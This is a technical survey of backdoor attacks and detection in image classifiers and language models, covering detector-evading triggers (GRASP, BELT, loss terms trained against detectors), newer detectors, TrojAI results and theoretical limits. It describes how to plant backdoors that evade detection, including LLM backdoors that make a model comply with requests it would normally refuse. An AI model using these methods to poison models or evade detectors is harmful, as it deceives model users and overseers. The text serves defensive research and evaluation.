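The detection results are mixed. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models lower anomaly indices than the clean model. On MS-Celeb-1M, it flagged both the backdoored models and the clean one, with similar indices. A user would have received a warning, but not because of the backdoor. For STRIP and SentiNet, the researchers report only that the entropy distributions and heatmaps looked similar to those of clean images.

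Both attacks work on pictures the classifier has never seen, so the triggers must share a feature that the classifier can learn. A fixed mask and pattern can't describe this feature, but another kind of search might find it.

### Why a search needs near-triggers

The attacker can also keep a small, fixed patch and make it harder for gradient descent to find. In an ordinary backdoored model, many patterns besides the exact patch activate the backdoor, often including copies with a few wrong pixels or slightly different colours. *BELT* calls these near-copies fuzzy triggers.

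Near-copies of the trigger help a search by gradient descent, which starts from a random pattern and repeatedly makes the small change that most reduces the loss. If patterns resembling the trigger already activate the backdoor, the loss slopes down towards the trigger from some distance away, and the search can follow that slope. If only the exact patch works, the loss drops only very close to the trigger, so the gradient at most starting points doesn't show which direction to search.

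In an invented example, a single number from 0 to 100 represents the pattern. The valley around the trigger is 40 units wide in one model and 2 units wide in another. Both valleys are equally deep, so the sides of the narrow one are 20 times steeper. Gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes, so a learning rate that moves the search half a unit in the wide valley moves it 10 units in the narrow one, which takes it out the other side. Smaller steps avoid this, but the search then takes longer and may settle in another dip.

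*Gradient Shaping*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, measures the width of this region using the "trigger effective radius". For one triggered image, this is the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that makes the model stop predicting the target class. The model's radius is the average over many images.

Zhu and colleagues measured this radius for ten published attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared it with how well Neural Cleanse detected each one. Attacks with a smaller radius were generally harder to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60). The triggers also differed in size, shape and visibility, so the comparison can't show that the radius is the cause. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed GRASP, a method that reduces the radius of an existing trigger.

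### The argument behind GRASP

GRASP adds cover samples to an ordinary poisoned dataset, in which mislabelled images carry the exact trigger. The cover samples carry the trigger with random noise added to its pixels and keep their correct labels. The network has to distinguish the exact trigger from the noisy copies, so its output must change quickly as an image approaches the trigger. The attacker only supplies data and can use GRASP with many existing triggers.

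Zhu and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first concerns the search. It treats the loss as a line made of straight segments and assumes that a search which enters the right valley takes steps too small to leave it. Let q be the share of possible starting points outside the valley and p the chance that a step from outside lands in it. Under these assumptions, the probability of having found the valley after n steps is

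P = 1 − q(1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented example, q is 0.6 for the wide valley and 0.98 for the narrow one. If p is 5% for the wide valley and 0.2% for the narrow one, the search has a 78% chance of finding the wide valley within 20 steps and a 6% chance of finding the narrow one.

The formula printed in the paper has (4 − p)ⁿ(1 − p) in place of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is wrong because it gives negative probabilities. The corrected version still supports the paper's conclusion that a wider valley is easier to find. But a real search adjusts thousands of pixel values at once, so a result for a single number can only suggest how it behaves. Another theorem covers functions of many variables, under a condition that makes them easier to minimise. It shows that the search converges faster where the output changes more slowly.

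The other main theorem explains why noisy cover samples make the output steeper. Suppose adding the trigger to a picture of a cat changes it by a distance of 4, measured over all pixels. After an ordinary attack, the model must switch from "cat" to "truck" somewhere along that distance. Now add a noisy copy that is 0.5 away from the triggered picture but still labelled "cat". To fit both labels, the model must switch within 0.5, so its output has to change about eight times as fast. According to the theorem, this works as long as the noise is smaller, on average, than the distance between the clean and triggered pictures.

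The theorem applies to one image at a time and assumes that the model labels the clean, triggered and noisy versions as the attacker intended. It concerns the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest change near the image, rather than the radius. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't derive a direct relationship between the amount of noise and the radius, so this part of the argument depends on their measurements.

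### How well GRASP evades detection

Zhu and colleagues applied GRASP to seven attacks and tested four detectors that reconstruct triggers. The table gives AUCs for four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with the VGG-16 network, without and then with GRASP. IMC uses a trigger designed to be hard to see, and Adap-Blend is the attack by Qi and colleagues that already includes cover samples.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-Arm | Search by Tao and colleagues |
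|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.799 → 0.547 | 0.840 → 0.561 | 0.853 → 0.601 | 0.918 → 0.802 |
| Composite | 0.679 → 0.535 | 0.659 → 0.586 | 0.701 → 0.610 | 0.852 → 0.729 |
| IMC | 0.680 → 0.559 | 0.642 → 0.553 | 0.769 → 0.719 | 0.798 → 0.711 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.671 → 0.542 | 0.665 → 0.563 | 0.682 → 0.572 | 0.769 → 0.628 |

GRASP lowered every AUC, and Neural Cleanse and TABOR did little better than guessing. But the search by Tao and colleagues still ranked a BadNets model with GRASP above a clean one about 80% of the time, so Zhu and colleagues' claim that GRASP defeats all known gradient-based searches is too strong. It is also unclear how many models each AUC represents, because the paper describes only two clean and two backdoored models for each dataset and network, too few to give a value such as 0.547 in a single comparison.

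Taking smaller steps didn't help Neural Cleanse. At the smallest step size tested, its AUC for BadNets with GRASP was still about 0.55.

GRASP hindered backdoor removal more than detection. On CIFAR-10, unlearning the trigger that TABOR reconstructed lowered attack success by 97.5 percentage points for an ordinary BadNets model, but by only 1.5 points for a GRASP model. The patterns reconstructed from GRASP models overlapped with the real trigger by less than 20%, and they often worked on clean models too. The searches had probably found natural backdoors, which exist without any attack.

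If an attacker narrows the radius so far that a little noise disables the trigger without affecting ordinary predictions, a user can stop the attack by adding that much noise to every input. The attacker therefore has to keep the radius above the model's normal tolerance for noise. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary BadNets triggers tolerated far more noise than clean images did, so an attacker can reduce the radius considerably before reaching that limit.

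GRASP also didn't make the trigger noticeably more fragile in most tests on altered images. With the strongest JPEG compression, the BadNets trigger worked on 39.2% of images without GRASP and 42.5% with it. With the largest change in brightness, it worked on 74.6% without GRASP and 69.2% with it. Heavy compression made the trigger much less effective in both cases.

### BELT and incomplete triggers

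BELT uses the same idea, but its cover samples carry an incomplete trigger instead of a noisy one. The attacker hides a random part of the patch and keeps the correct label. In the paper's comparison, incomplete patches narrowed the range of patterns that activate the backdoor slightly more than noisy ones did.

GRASP's radius is the smallest change that disables a trigger. *BELT* measures the largest change that a trigger can undergo and still work. These can be very different, because a trigger might tolerate a large change in colour but fail if a few important pixels change. The paper converts its measurement into a percentage called exclusivity:

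Excl = 1 − (‖δₘₐₓ‖ / ‖δᵦ‖)ᵏ

Here δₘₐₓ is the largest tolerated change that the researchers' search can find, δᵦ is the largest change that the pixel range allows, and k increases with the number of pixels in the trigger. An exclusivity of 0% means that even the most distorted version of the trigger may work, and 100% means that only the exact trigger works.

The table shows results for the BadNets patch. In the middle version of the attack, the attacker only supplies data. In the last version, the attacker also controls training and adds another term to the loss. MNTD classifies whole models as clean or backdoored, and MOTH is a repair method.

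| Measurement | Ordinary BadNets | BELT, data only | BELT, control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| Largest tolerated change, CIFAR-10 | 7.76 | 6.68 | 6.36 |
| AUC of MNTD, CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.758 | 0.776 |
| Attack success after MOTH, CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Attack success after MOTH, GTSRB | 38.3% | 77.6% | 99.7% |

In the data-only version, the largest tolerated change fell by only 14%, but the exponent k magnifies this into a rise in exclusivity from 0% to 84.6%. BELT removes the most distorted near-triggers, though many milder ones may remain.

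BELT still evaded Neural Cleanse. Its models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet all had average anomaly indices below 2 over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, the pattern that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the target class resembled the one from a clean model. ABS, which reconstructs triggers from suspicious neurons, also failed on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The paper didn't test the improved search by Tao and colleagues, which remained the best of the four detectors against GRASP on BadNets.

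BELT also affects detectors that never search for a trigger. STRIP blends each input with other pictures, which alters the patch. If the altered patch no longer activates the backdoor, the model's predictions become uncertain, as they do for a clean image. In a test on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, the entropy scores for the two sets overlapped substantially. SentiNet may cut out only part of the patch, which BELT has trained the model to ignore. The paper also shows overlapping results for SentiNet, but gives no error rates for either detector.

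STRIP caught Adap-Patch, which, like BELT, combines partial triggers with cover samples. But Adap-Patch uses a stronger trigger at run time than in training, while BELT uses the same patch in both and trains the model to reject weakened versions of it.

Attack success fell only slightly in the main tests. The data-only version succeeded on 99.98% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for ordinary BadNets, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 94.9%. In the MNTD tests, however, success fell from 99.7% to 85.3%. These less reliable backdoors may explain part of the fall in MNTD's AUC.

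Adding noise to the inputs wasn't an easy defence either, because it would make the model much less useful long before it disabled the backdoor. As the researchers increased the noise, attack success fell from 99.98% to 90.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 69.8%. The paper doesn't report how BELT responds to compression or to a printed trigger seen from different angles.

BELT had less effect on triggers that don't use a patch. Exclusivity on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 16% for a picture blended over the whole image, but only from 22% to 24% for an invisible trigger that varies between images. Most of the detection tests used BadNets, so they provide little evidence about whether BELT would improve these other attacks.

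### Training against the detector

An attacker who controls training doesn't have to guess which property of the trigger will matter. They can add the detector's own measurement to the training loss:

ℓ(clean images, y) + ℓ(triggered images, t) + λ · s

Here s is a number that the detector uses to recognise a backdoor, and λ sets its weight. For example, s could be the distance between the average features of real trucks and those of triggered images labelled "truck". The first two terms preserve clean accuracy and the attack, while the last moves the two groups closer together. Training can reduce s directly if s changes smoothly with the network's weights; otherwise, the attacker needs a substitute that does.

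In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) train a second network to distinguish the internal features of triggered and clean images, while the classifier learns to make those features indistinguishable. The attacker then doesn't need to choose one particular way to measure the distance between them. The method targets detectors that look for unusual features, so it doesn't by itself prevent a search from finding a small trigger.

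Mazeika and colleagues (2022), in *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, compared whole models instead of individual images. They trained backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, without targeting a particular detector. This made a wide range of detectors less effective, while the attacks still succeeded at a high rate. The triggers also became harder to reconstruct, although this wasn't a goal.

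The training-control version of BELT gives some idea of how much an extra loss term adds. Its term is

Σ ‖A(xₜ) − Cₜ‖² + Σ ‖A(x꜀) − Cᵧ‖²

where A gives an image's internal features and C is the average feature vector of a class, calculated from clean images. The first sum covers images with the full trigger and pulls them towards the centre of the target class. The second covers images with an incomplete trigger and pulls them towards the centre of their true class.

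As the earlier table shows, this made the backdoor more resistant to MOTH but didn't help against MNTD, whose AUC rose slightly. On GTSRB, the repair also reduced clean accuracy to 67.8%, so the model would have been of limited use. The extra term is best suited to hiding separate clusters of features in the training data, but none of the seven defences tested checks for these. A user who receives a finished model from the attacker usually couldn't run such a check, because they don't have the training data.

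The adaptive attacks on SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC suggest that this approach depends on the attacker knowing the defence's measurement in advance. The approach defeated SCALE-UP, but random noise could often disable the resulting trigger. It mostly failed against IBD-PSC, which usually amplified layers the attacker had not prepared for. Attackers evaded MM-BD with only a slight loss in the trigger's reliability.

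The attacker therefore has to control training and predict which detector the user will run. They may also have to accept a trigger that is less reliable or more sensitive to noise. A user can make the prediction harder by choosing the detector, or some of its random settings, after receiving the model.

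## Which detectors still work against weakened triggers?

Neural Cleanse compares a model's classes to find one with an unusually small trigger. Two detectors from 2025 use other signals. One measures how easily images change label when a program pushes them away from their own class. The other looks for any pattern of a permitted kind that changes nearly every prediction. Both did well on attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse, but neither research team tried to design an attack against its own detector.

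### Pushing images away from their own class

*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that trigger inversion often reconstructs something other than the trigger. For example, if Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes a face recogniser identify other people as Hugh Jackman, it may produce parts of Jackman's face instead of the attacker's sticker.

The program calculates the change that would make the model more confident in an image's current class and applies the opposite change. This moves the image away from that class without aiming for any particular other class, and the program records which class it ends up in. In a backdoored model, the trigger makes the target class easier to reach, so more images should end up there, and sooner.

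Suppose the program does this with 100 images of class 2 in a ten-class model. If 60 of them end up in class 3 and about five in each of the other eight classes, the program flags a possible backdoor from class 2 to class 3. It doesn't need a separate search for every target. On the PubFig face dataset, this stage took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

A second stage reconstructs the trigger more precisely. The user trains another model, fₛ, on their own clean data. The program then disturbs each part of an image x in turn and calculates

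Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖fₛ(x) − fₛ(xᵢ)‖

where f is the suspect model and xᵢ is the image with part i disturbed. Both models should react to a change in someone's nose, so the two terms largely cancel. Only the suspect model should react strongly to a change in the trigger. The program keeps the parts with middling scores, on the theory that the highest belong to ordinary features of the class and the lowest to noise. This stage took 541 seconds per image on PubFig, so Sun and colleagues run it only on the classes that the first stage flagged.

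The table shows the share of backdoored classes that each method found. The version of Neural Cleanse tested here includes an improvement from Tao and colleagues' search.

| Dataset | Attack | Neural Cleanse | Isolate Trigger, first stage | Isolate Trigger, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BadNets patch | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Stripes over the whole image | 11% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Two patches with different targets | 89% | 93% | 99% |
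| GTSRB | BadNets patch | 70% | 83% | 98% |
| GTSRB | Stripes over the whole image | 10% | 85% | 83% |
| PubFig | CASSOCK, a source-specific attack | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| PubFig | Horizontal class backdoor | 72% | 99% | 99% |

The clearest gain is on the stripes, which cover too much of the image for Neural Cleanse to detect. The last row is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues describe a smile as the trigger, while in the original horizontal class backdoor it was only the condition under which a separate trigger worked. If every smiling face activated their backdoor, they tested a different attack, without the condition that made the original hard to detect.

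The program also finds triggers in clean models. On clean MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models, its reconstructed patterns moved 81.4%, 73.7% and 90.5% of images into a single class. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the user can repair these natural backdoors too. But they give no false-alarm rate for whole models, so someone deciding whether to trust a supplier can't tell how seriously to take an alarm. That person would also need enough clean data to train the second model, which may be hard to get for a face recogniser.

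Sun and colleagues did not test an all-to-X attack. In their closest test, they put four triggers in one PubFig model. Each trigger had its own target, and all four also sent images from a few classes to a shared target. Isolate Trigger found 89.4% of the backdoored classes. The method might suit all-to-X attacks because it counts changes for each pair of classes and doesn't need one pattern that works on all images. It is not known whether a small patch would make the attacker's chosen class changes easy enough to stand out.

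Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker can change a trigger's appearance but still needs one. But the detector measures how readily labels change, and an attacker who controls training could try to make that similar for every class.

### Searching without access to the weights

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user can only submit images and read the model's output probabilities, as is usual for someone who buys a sealed program or uses an online service. The user has a few clean images but no weights, training data or other models for comparison.

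The user first chooses a kind of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. The program then searches for an effective trigger of that kind using simulated annealing, which needs no gradients. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving a patch, reshaping it or changing one of its pixels. It keeps changes that make the trigger more effective. It also keeps some that make the trigger worse, to escape local optima, but does so less often as the search continues. With 32 clean images and 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute per class on one graphics card.

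The program needs a way to tell whether a small change helped. The attack success rate on 32 images moves in steps of about three percentage points, so most small improvements leave it unchanged. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth score:

cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here b is the number of images, and δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The constant λ sets how sharply the score rises around δ = 0.

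In an invented example with λ = 10, a triggered image has a probability of 0.30 for "truck" and 0.45 for "cat", so δ is −0.15 and the image contributes 0.18 to the sum. After a small change to the trigger, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.40. The model still predicts "cat", but the contribution has risen to 0.45, which gives the program a signal that the change was in the right direction.

Popovic and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.6. Under their definition of δ, a score calculated with this λ cannot exceed 65%, yet they report scores close to 100%. They presumably calculated δ on a different scale, perhaps from the network's raw outputs.

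DeBackdoor flags a model if the best trigger it finds succeeds more than 95% of the time, a rate that most published attacks aim for. It judges each class separately, so it doesn't matter how many classes have backdoors. But the user has to limit the size of the trigger, because a large enough pattern will change the predictions of a clean model too. On MNIST, some triggers were 10×10 patches on 28×28 images, large enough to redraw a digit, and the AUC fell to 0.9. All the wrongly identified targets were the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

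DeBackdoor's AUC was 1.0 for patches on three other datasets and for blended patterns on all four. The tested models came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers had trained the backdoored models to resemble clean ones. DeBackdoor did better than all 39 entries, although the best entry used the weights of 1,000 labelled models.

DeBackdoor found most backdoors that worked on only one source class. When the trigger was a patch, it detected 88% to 100% of backdoored models on four datasets and flagged at most 4% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse detected 0% to 23% of the backdoored models. DeBackdoor's weakest results were on GTSRB, where it detected 76% of models with blended-pattern triggers and 74% of those with photographic-filter triggers.

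### DeBackdoor on all-to-all attacks

Popovic and colleagues tested all-to-all versions of two attacks, WaNet and LIRA, using the cyclic map. LIRA uses a network to generate faint noise for each image. The program searches with images from one source class at a time, and any source class should work because an all-to-all backdoor affects every class. For GTSRB, that means 42 searches, one for each possible target, compared with 1,806 for a trigger that works on a single unknown source class.

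DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.00 for both attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. The table gives the average score of the best trigger DeBackdoor found.

| Attack | Models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Clean | 28.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| WaNet | All-to-one | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | All-to-all | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| LIRA | Clean | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| LIRA | All-to-one | 75.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
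| LIRA | All-to-all | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

Despite the perfect AUC, the average LIRA score on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB was below the 95% threshold, so the standard rule would have missed many of these models. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for triggers that the program can only approximate, but a user with a single model would not know by how much.

The clean scores are identical for the all-to-one and all-to-all tests. They should differ, because a trigger that only has to work on one source class is easier to find, even in a clean model. If the all-to-all test reused the clean scores from the all-to-one test, the true gap between clean and all-to-all models is probably smaller than the one in the table.

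These tests cover two whole-image triggers and the maximum number of targets, but not the small patch used in Wang and colleagues' all-to-X tests, or attacks with two, five or eight targets.

Popovic and colleagues consider their central assumption hard to break because every backdoor needs a trigger that works most of the time. But an attacker can break it just by accepting a success rate of 70%. The narrow triggers of BELT and GRASP might also evade this search, because it too depends on near-copies of the trigger.

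### Seventeen rounds of TrojAI

The most extensive tests of trigger inversion come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

In each round, the organisers trained a large set of clean and backdoored models and divided it into three parts. They published the first part so that research teams could develop detectors. NIST kept the second part on its own computers and ran the teams' programs on it. Because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and gradually adjust it to the test models, the organisers held back the third part to check for overfitting. Later rounds gave teams fewer models to learn from, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

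Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table gives the highest AUC among three teams that used it.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Text classification and question answering | 5 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Simulated agents that learn by reward | 2 | 1.00, 1.00 |
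| Android malware, botnet traffic | 2 | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

Results varied between teams. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same models.

Reese and colleagues name several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's internal features. It takes a lot of computing time and careful tuning. It can also perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, as the nine white squares did in the Neural Cleanse tests, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

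The choice of models also favoured the detectors, because the organisers excluded backdoors that didn't work reliably enough. In the language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The high scores are therefore better evidence about strong triggers than about weakened ones.

Other teams trained a classifier to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights, such as the mean, spread and largest values of each layer. This approach doesn't depend on the trigger's size or its number of target classes, but it requires labelled models to learn from. In seven later rounds, one such method had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99. It scored 0.75 in the second object-detection round, where trigger inversion scored 0.93. It was also less accurate on larger models, probably because the backdoor's effect was spread over more weights.

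### Searches for less regular triggers

Several TrojAI teams extended trigger inversion to triggers that Neural Cleanse can't describe with a mask and a pattern. A method called FeatureRE looks for what triggered images have in common inside the network, even if the trigger changes each image differently. In tests that included BadNets and WaNet, it classified 93% of models correctly.

UNICORN, another of these methods, converts the image into a different form, such as a description of its frequencies, and searches there for a mask and pattern. It adjusts the conversion and the trigger together during the search. Across eight attacks, its reconstructed triggers succeeded on an average of 95.6% of images, though this is not a detection rate.

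ODSCAN has to handle narrow triggers like those BELT and GRASP produce. It scans object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them. To make the search easier, it considers only polygonal patches and concentrates on boxes whose labels are already starting to change. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds per model, while existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours. On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for adapted versions of older methods.

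Narrow triggers still made it harder to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The patches ODSCAN reconstructed for backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while those for clean models could work more than 50% of the time. Since the success rate was no longer enough to separate the two, ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each bounding box.

Ex-Ray reduces false alarms from natural backdoors. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes a model classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray finds the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes real cats from real dogs, by exchanging the neurons' activations between cat and dog images until the predictions swap. It then does the same for cats with and without the pattern. If the two groups overlap substantially, the pattern probably consists of ordinary dog features, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This raised the accuracy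 of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But an attacker might exploit this test with a trigger like that of Narcissus, which Ex-Ray might classify as natural because it consists of features typical of the target class.

### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Gradient descent works by making small changes, which isn't possible when swapping one word for another. PICCOLO therefore represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them until the model makes the wrong prediction. It doesn't have to find the complete trigger, because it then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. In tests on 3,839 models, including some from the 2021 TrojAI rounds, its AUC was about 0.9.

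The search may end with a mixture of many words that doesn't correspond to any real text. DBS, another method from the programme, prevents this by gradually lowering the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. DBS starts with a higher temperature because a low one would commit the search to one word too early. Repair using the triggers DBS reconstructed reduced attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%.

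These two methods were mainly for models that classify text. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, examines models that write text. It searches for the text the attacker wants the model to write, rather than for the trigger.

BAIT detects a backdoor by looking for the text the attacker trained the model to produce. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and backdoor training makes each token of the attacker's text likely to follow the one before. If the text is "Michael! He is the best!", as in one of the tests, adding "Michael" to an ordinary prompt may be enough to make the model write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, lets the model continue after several ordinary prompts, and checks whether the probability of each next token stays high. It flags the model if the resulting score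 exceeds 0.9.

This makes BAIT less sensitive to conditions on the trigger. In the composite attack used in its tests, the model writes the attacker's text only if one phrase appears in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's message. Training teaches the model to ignore either phrase alone, which would make the trigger hard to reconstruct but doesn't change the attacker's text. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. In both versions of the TrojAI round, it scored 1.00 on NIST's hidden models.

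Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe large language model security as unsolved. The backdoors in the TrojAI round used a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed text as the response. Other researchers have planted backdoors that use a subject, such as computer science, as the trigger and make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. BAIT would have no fixed text to reconstruct for these backdoors.

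### What weakening costs the attacker

An attack with a lower success rate is useful to an attacker only if the trigger appears in the model's inputs often enough. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model with many users, where a trigger may have many chances to work. They expect attacks with lower success rates to need fewer poisoned samples and leave fainter signs.

Detectors can sometimes find a trigger even when its success rate is low. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed triggers planted in an ImageNet model, and 100 people tried to recognise each one from a list of eight options. A TrojAI team entered FEUD, which reconstructs a pattern and then uses image generators to make it look more natural. The averages below cover the twelve triggers the organisers had revealed to competitors, four of each kind.

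| Kind of trigger | Average attack success | People who recognised FEUD's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.8% | 59% |
| Image style, such as elephant skin | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary object, such as a fork | 37.4% | 63% |

The object triggers worked much less often than the patch triggers, but people recognised them about as well. For the style triggers, guessing would give 12.5%. Results for the objects varied widely, from 88% for a sandwich to 3% for an apple. The competitors knew that the model had backdoors, so this tested reconstruction rather than detection. Even so, the kind of trigger seems to have mattered more than how often it worked.

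Another TrojAI experiment found a similar result for language models. The researchers used a linear probe, which finds the average difference between the network's internal values for triggered and ordinary inputs. The probe needs examples of the trigger, so a user couldn't run it on a suspect model, but it shows how visible the backdoor is inside the network. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Backdoors that worked less often were harder to detect overall, mostly because of the difference between the two training methods. Among backdoors trained with the delay, those that worked less often were slightly easier to detect, but the relationship was weak.

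Two 2026 papers tested attackers who knew the detector and weakened the signal it relies on. In *CLIP-Inspector*, which concerns models that match images with text, this reduced the attack's success by 30% to 40%, and the detector still found the backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, one adaptive trigger escaped the language-model detector, but other words then began to activate the backdoor too, and an input filter removed the trigger.

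### When combining detectors helps

The *CSO-LLM* result suggests using several kinds of detector, so that one can catch what another misses. Reese and colleagues tested combinations on the first nine TrojAI rounds. They trained a second program to combine the probabilities that existing detectors had given for each model. One version used a weighted sum that could ignore some detectors, and the other used a support vector machine, which can combine them in more complicated ways.

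The measure was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that output 50% for every model would score 0.69. On the test models, a combination of detectors beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. The table gives the results for the models the organisers had held back.

| Round | Task | Best single detector | Weighted sum | Support vector machine |
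|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Three text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

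A combination of detectors scored best in five rounds, and a single detector did in four. In two cases, a combination did worse than answering 50% every time. The combinations were probably overfitted to the test models, since their scores changed by more than 50% on average between the test and held-back models, compared with 14% for the best single detector.

Many of the detectors were also successive versions from the same team. In the first round, the average correlation between detectors' answers on the test models was 0.87. Combining detectors can't correct mistakes they share.

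The same applies to weakened triggers, though these rounds didn't test them separately. An all-to-X attack can defeat both Neural Cleanse and STRIP because both assume that the trigger overrides the source class. Adding a third detector that assumes this would help little. Searching for triggers one source class at a time, or checking the weights, uses a different signal that the attacker would also have to hide.

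Each additional detector also adds false alarms. If each detector independently flags 5% of clean models, and a user rejects any model that at least one detector flags, two detectors reject 9.8% of clean models and five reject 22.6%. To keep the total at 5%, the user would have to set each of the five to flag only about 1% of clean models, which makes each one more likely to miss a weak trigger.

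## Is there a limit to what any detector can find?

Every detector described so far relies on an assumption about the trigger or its effects, and attackers have learned to violate many of these assumptions. Theoretical work suggests that any detector must assume something of this kind. It also describes backdoors that no practical detector could find, although these differ from the ones that poisoned data usually produces.

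### Hats and tennis balls

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is just another feature of the training data. Without assumptions about the data or the attack, a detector has no basis for telling it apart from a natural feature.

They support this with examples, not a formal proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained network tended to classify other pictures as cats if someone added a hat. Nothing in the altered data was clearly wrong, since real photos can also show cats wearing hats.

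Natural backdoors don't require altered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to answer "deer". The hat differs from the antlers because someone added the hat on purpose, but the pictures don't show that.

Khaddaj and colleagues find that every type of defence they review relies on an assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and defences based on clustering assume that triggered images look different inside the network. Others assume that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean images, an assumption that clean-label attacks can violate.

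The argument rules out a detector that works without any assumptions, but some assumptions may still hold for most real attacks. It also covers only what someone can learn from the data, and a defender who knows who contributed each picture has more information than that.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure strength by how much one more example of a feature changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when the training set contains k other examples of it. The strength is

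s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here is a margin, which is high when the model confidently gives an image its training label. If the average margin on triggered images rises from 1.00 with 250 triggered training images to 1.02 with 251, the trigger's strength at 250 is 0.02. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images.

Their detector estimates these effects with datamodels, which predict how a network's output on one image depends on which other images were in its training set. The researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and fitted a weight for every pair of images. A large weight means training on one image raises the margin on the other. The detector then looks for a group of images with large weights between them.

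If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the datamodels are accurate enough, the group with the highest score contains exactly the triggered images. Finding that group is too slow in practice, so the detector uses an approximate search, which doesn't have the same guarantee. The detector removes the highest-scoring images, usually 10% of the training set, and the user trains a new model on the rest.

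Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on triggered images for four of them, so a higher figure means the defence worked better. ISPL is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help with clean images.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | ISPL | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
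| Changed labels | 5% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
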